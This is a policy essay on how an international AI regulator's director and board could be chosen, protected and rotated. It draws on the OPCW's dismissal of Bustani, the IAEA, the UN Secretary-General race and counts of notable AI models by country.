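The United States first asked Brazil to arrange a quiet departure for Bustani. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, also pressed Bustani to resign, and when he refused, Bolton said something like "Now we'll do it the other way," a former OPCW official told the Sun Journal. In March the United States put a motion of no confidence to the board. The motion needed the support of 28 of the 41 members and failed, with 17 in favor, five against and 18 abstaining.

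The United States then called a special session of the assembly, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Russia, China, Brazil, Iran, Mexico, Cuba and Belarus voted against. OPCW's *The First Special Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2002) records that the chairman then credited Bustani with making the organisation "one of the foremost" in multilateral disarmament.

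The assembly's voting rule made this possible. Abstentions count against a motion on the OPCW's board, but the assembly counts only votes for and against. The 48 states that voted for the motion were 87% of those voting for or against, but fewer than half of the 98 that took part. Under a rule like the board's, the motion would have needed at least 66 votes. The motion that failed on the board would have passed under the assembly's rule, by 17 votes to five.

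Money probably explains many of the abstentions. The United States paid 22% of the budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues. According to *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (Mills, 2002), the US ambassador said that all American funding would stop if Bustani stayed, and that Washington was prepared to "bring the Organization down". By the same account, the European Union had already told Bustani to resign for the organisation's sake because the United States would not give way. The account is unofficial and its wording may be inexact, but it fits what Brugger heard.

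Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision, which no employment tribunal could review. In *Judgment No. 2232*, issued in July 2003, the judges ruled that ending an international official's contract early is an administrative decision, even when the motives are political. They found the official reason, "lack of confidence", extremely vague, and noted that Bustani never had a chance to defend himself before an independent body.

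The ILO Administrative Tribunal also held, as a general principle, that a fixed term protects a director's independence, and that it can't if the states that appoint the director may dismiss the director whenever they like. The judges accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing. They set aside the assembly's decision and awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs.

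Bustani hadn't asked for his job back. Members had given it to Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina a year before the ruling (Gordon 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*). The OPCW paid the damages out of a budget that all its members fund, so the ruling cost the United States very little.

### Why ElBaradei survived

Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian diplomat, had led the IAEA since 1997 and wanted a third term in 2005. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, he reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme, and American inspectors later confirmed this. Some Western officials blamed him for not declaring that Iran's violations amounted to non-compliance, a finding that would have sent the case to the Security Council. He replied that his job was to report the facts and that member states had to decide what to do about them.

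The United States officially objected that no head of a UN body should serve more than two terms, a non-binding recommendation that some UN members had adopted in Geneva. But ElBaradei's two predecessors had each served at least four. *The Washington Post* reported that the US government had intercepted dozens of his calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for grounds to force him out.

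In theory, ElBaradei was easier to block than Bustani. He needed the support of two-thirds of the board to stay in office, so the United States needed only 11 allies to stop him. It also had financial leverage, because it paid about a quarter of the agency's budget. But it needed another candidate. Australia's foreign minister and two Japanese diplomats turned the job down, and the agency's questions about Brazil's and South Korea's nuclear programmes damaged possible candidates from those countries. Pomper's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* describes a circular problem in which potential candidates wanted support before they would stand, but had to stand to get it.

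France, Germany and many developing countries backed ElBaradei for a third term. The United States dropped its opposition in June 2005, and within a week the board recommended him by consensus (Pomper, 2005, *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*). Colin Powell's former chief of staff told Senate investigators that Bolton had "overstepped his bounds" in the campaign against ElBaradei.

### What protects a director

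Bustani and ElBaradei had both displeased the United States, and neither of their organisations had a rule for dismissing its head. The main difference was that European allies of the United States supported ElBaradei, while many of them voted to remove Bustani. A director therefore needs support from countries that a powerful member doesn't want to offend, and rules can make that support more effective but can't replace it.

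A better rule for an AI body would require the votes of two-thirds of all members, not just of those voting, to dismiss a director. States that were afraid to vote no could then protect the director by abstaining. The treaty should also list the grounds for dismissal and require a hearing first, because damages paid a year later do not protect a director's independence.

Protecting the budget is harder. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state loses its vote only after falling about two years behind on its payments, so a large contributor can withhold money and still vote. The director would have been much harder to push out if the organization hadn't been weeks from missing payroll. An AI body could cap each country's share at, say, 10%, though the other members would then have to pay more. It could also keep a reserve large enough to run inspections for a year without its largest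 contributor.

### CERN and ITER

The director of a laboratory is usually a scientist or an engineer, and the council can judge the director's results by whether the machine works. CERN's council chose Mark Thomson, a British particle physicist, for five years from January 2026. He succeeded Fabiola Gianotti, an Italian physicist who served two terms. ITER's council appointed Pietro Barabaschi, an Italian engineer, in 2022, after Bernard Bigot died in office.

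Under CERN's convention, the council needs the votes of 17 of its 25 members to appoint or dismiss a director. ITER requires all seven members to agree to either decision. A single member can therefore block a candidate, but it can also prevent the other six from replacing a director, which is a serious risk for a project that is running late.

### The deadlock over the next UN Secretary-General

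Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate for UN Secretary-General. Security Council Report's *First Security Council Straw Poll on UN Secretary-General Candidates* (2026) explains that the Council tests candidates in informal ballots before it makes a recommendation. Members can encourage a candidate, discourage one or express no opinion. In the sixth such poll in 2016, 13 members encouraged António Guterres and none opposed him, NDTV reported.

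The Council held its tenth poll of the current race on 30 November 2026 and still had no winner. Guterres leaves office on 31 December. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gave these results for four of the candidates:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Of which permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
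| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Without the veto, Grynspan would have had two votes more than she needed. Nusseibeh was one vote short but had only one permanent member against her, down from three on 20 November. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group says most diplomats are now focused on these two, though he thinks new candidates could still appear.

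The UN Charter doesn't cover a failure to agree on the next Secretary-General, as *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (Massoud, 2026) points out. Some diplomats expect one of Guterres's deputies to act as caretaker. A caretaker would leave several AI projects without a permanent head, including the fund for AI that Guterres announced in July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes carrying that work forward as a key task for the next Secretary-General.

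A veto also weakens a director already in office. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom the other 14 Council members supported. ElBaradei faced similar American opposition in 2005 but kept his job, because no IAEA member had a veto. Organisations that decide by consensus can have the same problem as those with a veto. According to Third World Network, US opposition delayed Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala's appointment as head of the World Trade Organization until after Joe Biden won the 2020 election.

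### The director in the AI drafts

Under the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the board alone chooses the director and can recall one at any time. The draft lists no grounds for recall and requires no hearing, so it would give the board the kind of unrestricted power to dismiss that the tribunal condemned in Bustani's case. It also leaves unclear whether the two-thirds majority needed for recall means two-thirds of all 15 members or of those voting. If only the votes cast count, seven members could dismiss the director at a meeting with the minimum quorum of ten.

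A director under this treaty would have more reason to fear dismissal than one at the IAEA. The director can make 30-day emergency changes to the limit on training runs, the size of computing cluster that the rules apply to, and the boundaries of banned research. A month's halt could cost a company a great deal of money, and its government would know that the director was responsible.

Thirty days is a sensible compromise, since a dangerous discovery could spread before a board of 15 governments had agreed on a response. However, the draft should allow the director only to tighten the rules, because a later vote cannot undo a training run that went ahead under a looser limit. It should also stop the director from reissuing the same change when the thirty days end.

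The board can keep such a director in check by refusing to approve a bad decision, which then lapses while the director stays in the job. The power of recall could therefore be limited to misconduct or incapacity.

If the two-member board in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft picks the director, the United States and China can each veto any candidate. Two governments may reach a compromise sooner than five, but a director who needed the support of both for a second term would have good reason to avoid displeasing either.

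### One term or two

Renewable terms give voters leverage over a director. With a 15-member board and a two-thirds rule, six members can block a second term, so the five permanent members in the book's treaty would need only one other member to do so. A single non-renewable term of six or seven years would remove that leverage, but it would also force out good directors and keep weak ones in office longer.

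ElBaradei kept resisting American pressure while he was seeking a third term, which is some evidence against the worry. But he had strong supporters, and a director with less support might have been more cautious. The director of an AI regulator could halt a powerful country's most valuable project, so a single six-year term looks safer.

The prospect of another job can tempt a director. Rafael Grossi is running for UN Secretary-General while he leads the IAEA, so he needs the consent of the Security Council's five permanent members. All five sit on the IAEA's board, and they disagree about Iran. Even a director who ignores that pressure will face suspicion. An AI body could bar its director from seeking another international post while in office and from working for an AI company for several years afterwards.

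### Scientist or diplomat

CERN needs a director who understands accelerators, and a joint AI laboratory would need one who understands AI. It is less clear that a regulator needs a technical expert. Bustani, ElBaradei, Amano and Grossi were all diplomats. Much of their work was persuading governments to admit inspectors and accept unwelcome findings, and even a brilliant engineer might be bad at that.

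However, none of them could change the treaty's technical limits alone. A director with that power would have to judge, perhaps within a day, whether a new training method reduces the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. A diplomat would have to trust the staff's judgment, while a specialist could question it. But many of the best-qualified specialists have worked for the companies the agency would regulate, and some still own shares in them.

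The treaty could require the director to get written agreement from a chief scientist, whom the board appoints separately, before issuing an emergency change. This would delay the change by a few hours and protect the director from accusations of acting for political reasons.

### Should an American or a Chinese citizen hold the post?

By custom, no citizen of a permanent member of the Security Council becomes UN Secretary-General. The IAEA has no such custom, and its first director, Sterling Cole, was American. In 1991 the Philippines complained that all the directors so far had come from two countries, according to an IAEA record. The next three directors came from Egypt, Japan and Argentina.

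Great powers care about a director's nationality even when the rules don't restrict it. According to Mills, Ambassador Mahley said the United States would not allow a Russian to lead the OPCW, and he listed Bustani's promotion of a Russian official among his complaints. The United States and China would probably object in the same way to each other's citizens leading an AI regulator, because the director would see inspectors' reports on both countries' data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW's director to take no instructions from any government, but a similar promise from the AI regulator's director would reassure neither country.

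An organisation needs only one director, and Canada, Britain, Singapore, South Korea and others have plenty of qualified people. Although the United States and China have much of the world's expertise, the founders could keep the top post for citizens of other countries and give the two countries one deputy each. They should consider candidates' careers as well as their nationality, since a Canadian who has spent 20 years at an American AI company might worry Beijing as much as an American would.

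Candidates also shouldn't need their own government's support, because a director who owes the job to several countries has less reason to favour one. The UN already lets candidates stand without that support. Chile withdrew its nomination of Michelle Bachelet in March 2026, but she stayed in the race because Brazil and Mexico had nominated her too.

### Directors who outlast their boards

A director gains influence whenever board members leave. At the IAEA, elected members serve two years, so most members voting on a director's reappointment weren't on the board four years earlier. The countries with designated seats stay on the board and remember what the director promised.

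If an AI body replaced its whole board every year, a director with a four-year term would work with four different boards. Each new board would know less than the director about past inspections, unfinished disputes and the reasons for the current limits. Its members would find it hard to reject an emergency change in their first 30 days, especially if the only people who could explain the change worked for the director.

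Fast turnover could also make a director less secure, because the members who made the appointment would soon be gone and their successors might feel no loyalty to the choice. Bustani lost American support after a change of government in Washington. Mahley reportedly told the American staff that removing Bustani would correct an error of the previous administration.

A board with short terms would therefore need its own source of advice. It could hire a few technical experts who report to the members, have full access to the inspectors' findings and keep their jobs when the board changes.

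## Should the board change every year because AI moves fast?

None of the drafts for an AI body would replace the whole board every year, but there is a reasonable argument for doing so. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and chips, reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling about every nine months. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about sixfold during a two-year term. A board chosen at the start could still be voting long after the technology had changed, and perhaps after other countries had taken the lead. Shorter terms would also give companies and powerful governments less time to win over a member, and each country would get its turn sooner.

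The answer depends on whether the member states, the test they have to pass, or the people they send would change each year. The IAEA's board picks the designated states every year, but the test has hardly changed since 1956 and mostly the same countries pass it. An AI body could instead keep its members for several years while updating the test.

Governments can replace their delegates to the board whenever they like, so a treaty has little reason to make them do it every year. Forced turnover might help if companies were courting delegates with job offers, but a ban on taking such jobs for a few years would deal with that more directly.

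### Has the ranking of countries changed?

The case for changing the states on the board every year depends on the leading countries changing about as fast as the technology. One way to check this is the yearly count of "notable" AI models by country from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute. The count uses Epoch AI's database of models that advanced the state of the art, had historical significance or attracted many citations.

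Suppose an AI body had reserved five seats for the countries with the most notable models. The table shows which countries would have qualified. The 2023 counts come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), the 2024 counts from Bett's *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024* (2025), and the 2025 counts from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The 2025 counts are the latest for a full year, so they would have decided the seats for 2026.

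| Seat | 2023 counts | 2024 counts | 2025 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States (61) | United States (40) | United States (50) |
| 2 | China (15) | China (15) | China (30) |
| 3 | France (8) | France (3) | South Korea (5) |
| 4 and 5 | Germany (5), and one of Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom (4 each) | Two of Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia (1 each) | Two of Canada, France and the United Kingdom (1 each) |

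The 2024 and 2025 counts cover only selected places, so the ties might include other countries with one model. Hong Kong also had one model in 2025, but it is part of China, so it could hardly claim its own seat.

The United States and China would have kept their seats throughout, and they are far ahead on other measures too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. Using Epoch's database, Poleg found that by August 2026 the two accounted for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models.

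The race between the United States and China is much closer than the table suggests. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%. China could plausibly take the lead during a single board's term. This would not change the board's membership, because both countries would already be on it, and it would matter only if votes followed a formula, as they did at Intelsat.

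The ranking has changed lower down. South Korea was not among the ten countries Stanford HAI listed for 2023, but it came third for 2025. Germany was fourth for 2023 and unlisted for 2025. A yearly check would have picked up South Korea's rise, which a list fixed in 2023 would have missed. How much a yearly check would achieve therefore depends on the number of reserved seats. With two seats, it would have changed nothing in these three years, and with ten it would mostly have meant ranking countries that had one model or none.

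Which countries lead in AI depends at least as much on the measure as on the year. Stanford HAI also publishes a broader ranking that combines 42 indicators, including research papers, investment and legislation. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) explains that a panel of experts helped set the weights, and that the United States has come first every year since 2018. The top five in the 2024 edition were the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India and the United Arab Emirates, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024).

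That edition and the 2023 model counts cover roughly the same period, but switching from one to the other would replace two or three of the five countries, depending on which country won the tie for the last seat. Using model counts alone, two years of AI progress would replace between one and three. The two measures differ most clearly on India. A later edition of the broader ranking put India third, ahead of South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd in AI Competitiveness After US and China*, but India doesn't appear in any of the three years of model counts above.

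### The trouble with a ranking made every year

Yearly rankings also depend on provisional figures. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count doubled from 15 models in 2024 to 30 in 2025, but Stanford HAI found that the number of new models fell in every major area in 2025. Both can be right only if Epoch added at least 16 Chinese models to its 2024 list after the first count. The first count would then have missed more than half of China's 2024 models.

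China would have had its seat either way, but a single late addition could decide which of the countries tied on one model each sat on the board for a year. Those countries could also influence the count fairly easily. Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a government could gain a model by getting one of its researchers onto a team whose model would be counted.

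A board elected every year would also be less up to date than it sounds. The UN now elects new members of the Security Council in June, and they take their seats the following January. If an AI body copied that calendar, it might choose members in June 2027 using figures for 2026. Those members would serve from January to December 2028, when the figures would be two years old. The IAEA's board has a shorter delay, because it designates members in about June for a year that starts in September.

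### How often each country would sit

Elected seats don't depend on who leads in AI, so the reasons to change them every year are fairness and limiting capture. If N states share s seats and each term lasts T years, it takes N/s terms for every state to have a turn, so each state sits once every N × T / s years.

If an AI body had 100 members and a board like the one described in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with five permanent seats and ten elected ones, the other 95 members would share the ten elected seats. Each would serve, on average, once every 19 years with two-year terms (95 × 2 / 10) and once every 9.5 years with one-year terms.

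A government that would otherwise wait 19 years for a seat would probably welcome one-year terms, since few ministers plan that far ahead. But its total time on the board would stay the same, because it would sit twice as often for half as long. The table compares one-year and two-year terms, assuming that half the seats come up each year under two-year terms and that a new member needs six months to learn the job.

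| | Two-year terms | One-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Elected members replaced each year | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Share of the whole board replaced each year | One third | Two thirds |
| Each state's time on the board in 19 years | 24 months | 24 months |
| Of which after learning the job | 18 months | 12 months |
| Experienced members in the first half of each year | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Under one-year terms, a state would have to learn the job twice in 19 years, since few of the people it sent the first time would still be around nine years later. It would lose a third of its useful time on the board as a result. For the first half of every year, only the five permanent members would have experience.

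The formula also assumes that states take equal turns, but they don't. Japan, for example, has had twelve terms on the Security Council. The number of states that had never been elected to the council fell from 80 to 61 between 2000 and June 2024, according to Chapter 3 of the online supplement to Sievers and Daws's handbook on the council's procedure. But of the about 125 seats that the General Assembly filled in that period, only 21, or about one in six, went to states winning their first term.

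One-year terms would create twice as many openings as two-year terms, but larger countries might take many of the extra ones. Shorter terms would help small states less than a limit on how many terms a state can serve before every willing member of its group has had one. The Daily Herald notes that governments often campaign for years for a Security Council seat. With one-year terms on the board, they would have to campaign twice as often for the same time in office.

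### The IAEA's three yearly seats

Until 1973, the IAEA required yearly rotation for three of its board seats, which were reserved for uranium producers and a supplier of technical assistance. No country could hold one of these seats two years in a row.

The statute reserved the two producers' seats for Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. Terms lasted one year, so each country sat every other year. Czechoslovakia and Portugal went first in 1957, so Belgium and Poland had to follow in 1958, and the first pair had to return in 1959. The board lists that Mayhew found fit this pattern, with Czechoslovakia and Portugal back in the seats in 1963. The seats changed hands every year, but only among these four countries, and the board had no real choice to make.

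Meanwhile the list went out of date. Belgium had been a major producer because of the uranium mined in its colony, the Congo. The Congo became independent in 1960, but Belgium stayed on the list until the category disappeared in 1973, and nobody added the Congo.

The third seat was more open, since the statute named no candidates for it. Sweden held it in 1957 and Norway in 1963. Few countries could give much technical help, so this seat may also have gone to only a small group, though two years are too few to be sure.

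This is only weak evidence against yearly rotation. The objections Mayhew records were mainly to giving producers and suppliers privileged seats at all. In 1956, for example, the Philippines proposed that the assembly elect all three seats. Rotating three seats on a board of 23 to 25 members also did little to disrupt its work. The experience is more useful as a warning that a board can change members every year without admitting anyone new.

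### How long new members take to learn the job

The six-month figure in the table comes from the Security Council. *Preparing incoming Council members under the new election timetable* (Sievers and Daws, 2016) cites one elected member's view that it takes at least that long to learn how the council works. Other newcomers called the transition "brutal".

These are a few diplomats' impressions, but the council's behaviour supports them. It has repeatedly given new members more preparation, which it would hardly have done if they were coping well without it. For the council's first 55 years, new members could not attend its closed consultations until their terms began. In 2000 the council let them observe for one month beforehand, and it extended this to six weeks in 2006 and three months in 2016. Since 2019 newcomers have also been allowed to watch members negotiate the texts of decisions,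 and they receive the council's documents five months before they take office, according to *2019 presidential note expands access of incoming elected members* (Sievers and Daws, 2020).

The Procedure of the UN Security Council points out that a new member may have to lead the council in its first month, because the presidency rotates monthly in alphabetical order. Yearly handovers also take time. Members agreed a month late on who would chair the council's committees in 2025, and had to use contingency rules in the meantime. With ten new members a year instead of five, members would have more posts to bargain over each January.

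The work of an AI board might be easier to learn than the Security Council's in one respect, because the board would deal with one subject instead of wars on several continents. But members would have to understand inspection reports and judge whether a new training method made the current limits unsafe. A diplomat with no technical background could easily need more than six months to learn to do that.

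### Who gains when the members are new

A board full of newcomers benefits its permanent members most. On the UN Security Council, whoever drafts a resolution has a large say in what it requires. The International Peace Institute's *Lessons from E10 Engagement* (2022) found that France, the United Kingdom and the United States still dominated the drafting. Elected members had begun to draft more, partly because some handed their subjects on to their elected successors. Such handovers are harder when everyone who knows a subject leaves at the same time.

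New members can't do much about the permanent members' formal powers either. In June 2026 the General Assembly elected five members to the Security Council. CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council* argued that the council's dysfunction would continue regardless, because permanent members could still veto action, as Russia had just done over its strikes on Ukraine. If the United States and China had permanent seats with vetoes on an AI board, changing the other members every year would barely change what the board could do.

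New members also depend more on the director and staff, and perhaps on the companies. A new delegation with no experts at home may ask a model's developers what it can do, and the developers will have their own view of whether the board should restrict it.

Short terms give a company or government less time to cultivate a particular member, which would help against influence that takes years to build. But American aid to elected members of the Security Council rose around the time they were elected and fell when they left, which weakens the claim that short terms prevent capture. A donor that can adjust so quickly can turn to the next member. One-year terms also give members less time to build the knowledge that would let them resist. The ban on immediate re-election frees members from having to please anyone for votes, but it also means they can't lose their seats for doing a bad job.

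### Staggering, overlap and advisers

Supporters of yearly terms can partly answer these objections by proposing staggered terms. An AI body could replace five of its ten elected members in January and the other five in July. If new members take six months to learn the job, five members would always be experienced, whereas replacing all ten at once would leave none experienced for half the year. Two-year terms with five members replaced each January would still be better, because five members would be experienced in the first half of the year and all ten in the second. Staggered one-year terms would also require the assembly to hold two elections a year.

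Overlap would help more, because new members who watched the board for six months before they could vote might start their year ready to work. But each government would commit people for 18 months to get 12 months of votes, which removes much of the point of a short term. Meetings would also get crowded. The Security Council already has 20 delegations in some of its closed meetings in the last three months of the year, and replacing all ten elected members at once would raise that to 25.

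Secrecy would be a bigger problem for an AI regulator, because each observer is another government that learns what inspectors found in a data centre. In exceptional circumstances, any Security Council member can ask to keep newcomers out of a particular closed meeting. On an AI board, the United States or China might make that request whenever the board discussed one of their companies, and those are the cases newcomers would most need to follow.

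Permanent technical advisers could provide some of the board's missing institutional memory. They would be especially useful to countries with few specialists, which need good advice to use their votes well. The former IAEA employee writing in Envoy recalled senior officials from developing countries taking part in the agency's decisions, although their countries had little scientific capacity in many of the fields they governed. If the board relied heavily on permanent advisers, however, the advisers could become as influential as the staff they are meant to check.

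Elected members can also help each other. In 2018 the Security Council's ten elected members agreed on ways to work together, and that November they met in Pretoria with the five states about to join them, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council. With yearly terms, no members would stay on to continue this cooperation.

To share influence more widely, an AI body could rotate the chair instead of the seats. The European AI Board, through which EU countries coordinate how they apply the EU's AI law, has a rotating chair. Plans to elect a chair stalled, and MLex expected the rotation to continue until June 2026 (*EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*). Rotation spares members an argument over whom to choose. To avoid the Security Council's problem of members chairing in their first month, the rules could limit the post to members in their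 second year, which requires terms of at least two years.

### Keeping the members and updating the test

Two-year elected terms, with half the seats changing each year, would keep experience on the board. The body could still check every year which countries deserve the seats reserved for leaders in AI. That check should use measures the members have already agreed on, so that they don't argue every year over how to weight them. A technical group could report each year on whether the measures still work, and the assembly could replace any measure that has clearly failed without waiting for the next full review.

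The counts of notable models suggest that the yearly check also needs some protection against noise. One option is to add up three years of figures. Using the published counts and treating countries missing from a chart as having no models, the totals for 2023 to 2025 are:

| Country | Notable models, 2023–25 |
|---|---|
| United States | 151 |
| China | 60 |
| France | 12 |
| Canada | 6 |
| Germany, Israel, South Korea, United Kingdom | 5 each |

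This would stop one lucky or unlucky year from deciding a seat, but it would be slow to reward a country that rose quickly. South Korea, for example, came third in 2025 but would still be in a four-way tie for the last seat.

A better rule might be to let a country in as soon as it qualifies but remove it only after it has failed to qualify two years in a row. South Korea would have gained a seat in 2026. Germany would have lost its seat after missing the top five in both 2024 and 2025. France, with one model in 2025, would have kept its seat for at least another year even if it lost the tie. The board would need a spare seat or two, because more than five countries could be entitled to seats at once. The IAEA already lets its number of designated seats vary.

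A yearly process is too slow for changes that happen in weeks. If a new method made dangerous models much cheaper to train, a board chosen the previous month would need to set a new limit just as urgently as one chosen two years before. The response would depend on how fast the board could meet and vote, and on whether someone could act until it did. The book's treaty lets the director make 30-day emergency changes, which are a much better response to fast progress than frequent elections.

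The test should also not reward governments for building capable models, because the body is set up to limit the training of dangerous AI. In 2025 a single notable model was enough to tie for fourth place, so a government that wanted a seat might pay for a national model it would not otherwise have built. A yearly check would make this more tempting, because the government could win a seat the next year.

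Computing power has a similar drawback, but it would be easier to measure once inspections had begun, while information about models is getting scarcer. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about how they trained several of their largest systems. Stanford HAI and Epoch AI are also both based in the United States, and China would be unlikely to let American organisations decide who sat on the board. The regulator's own inspectors could count the chips in each country's data centres instead.

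Basing seats on inspected chips would also give countries a reason to declare their chips. This could influence a country near the cut-off, which would have to show inspectors everything it had to qualify. It would have little effect on China, which would get a seat without declaring its smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.
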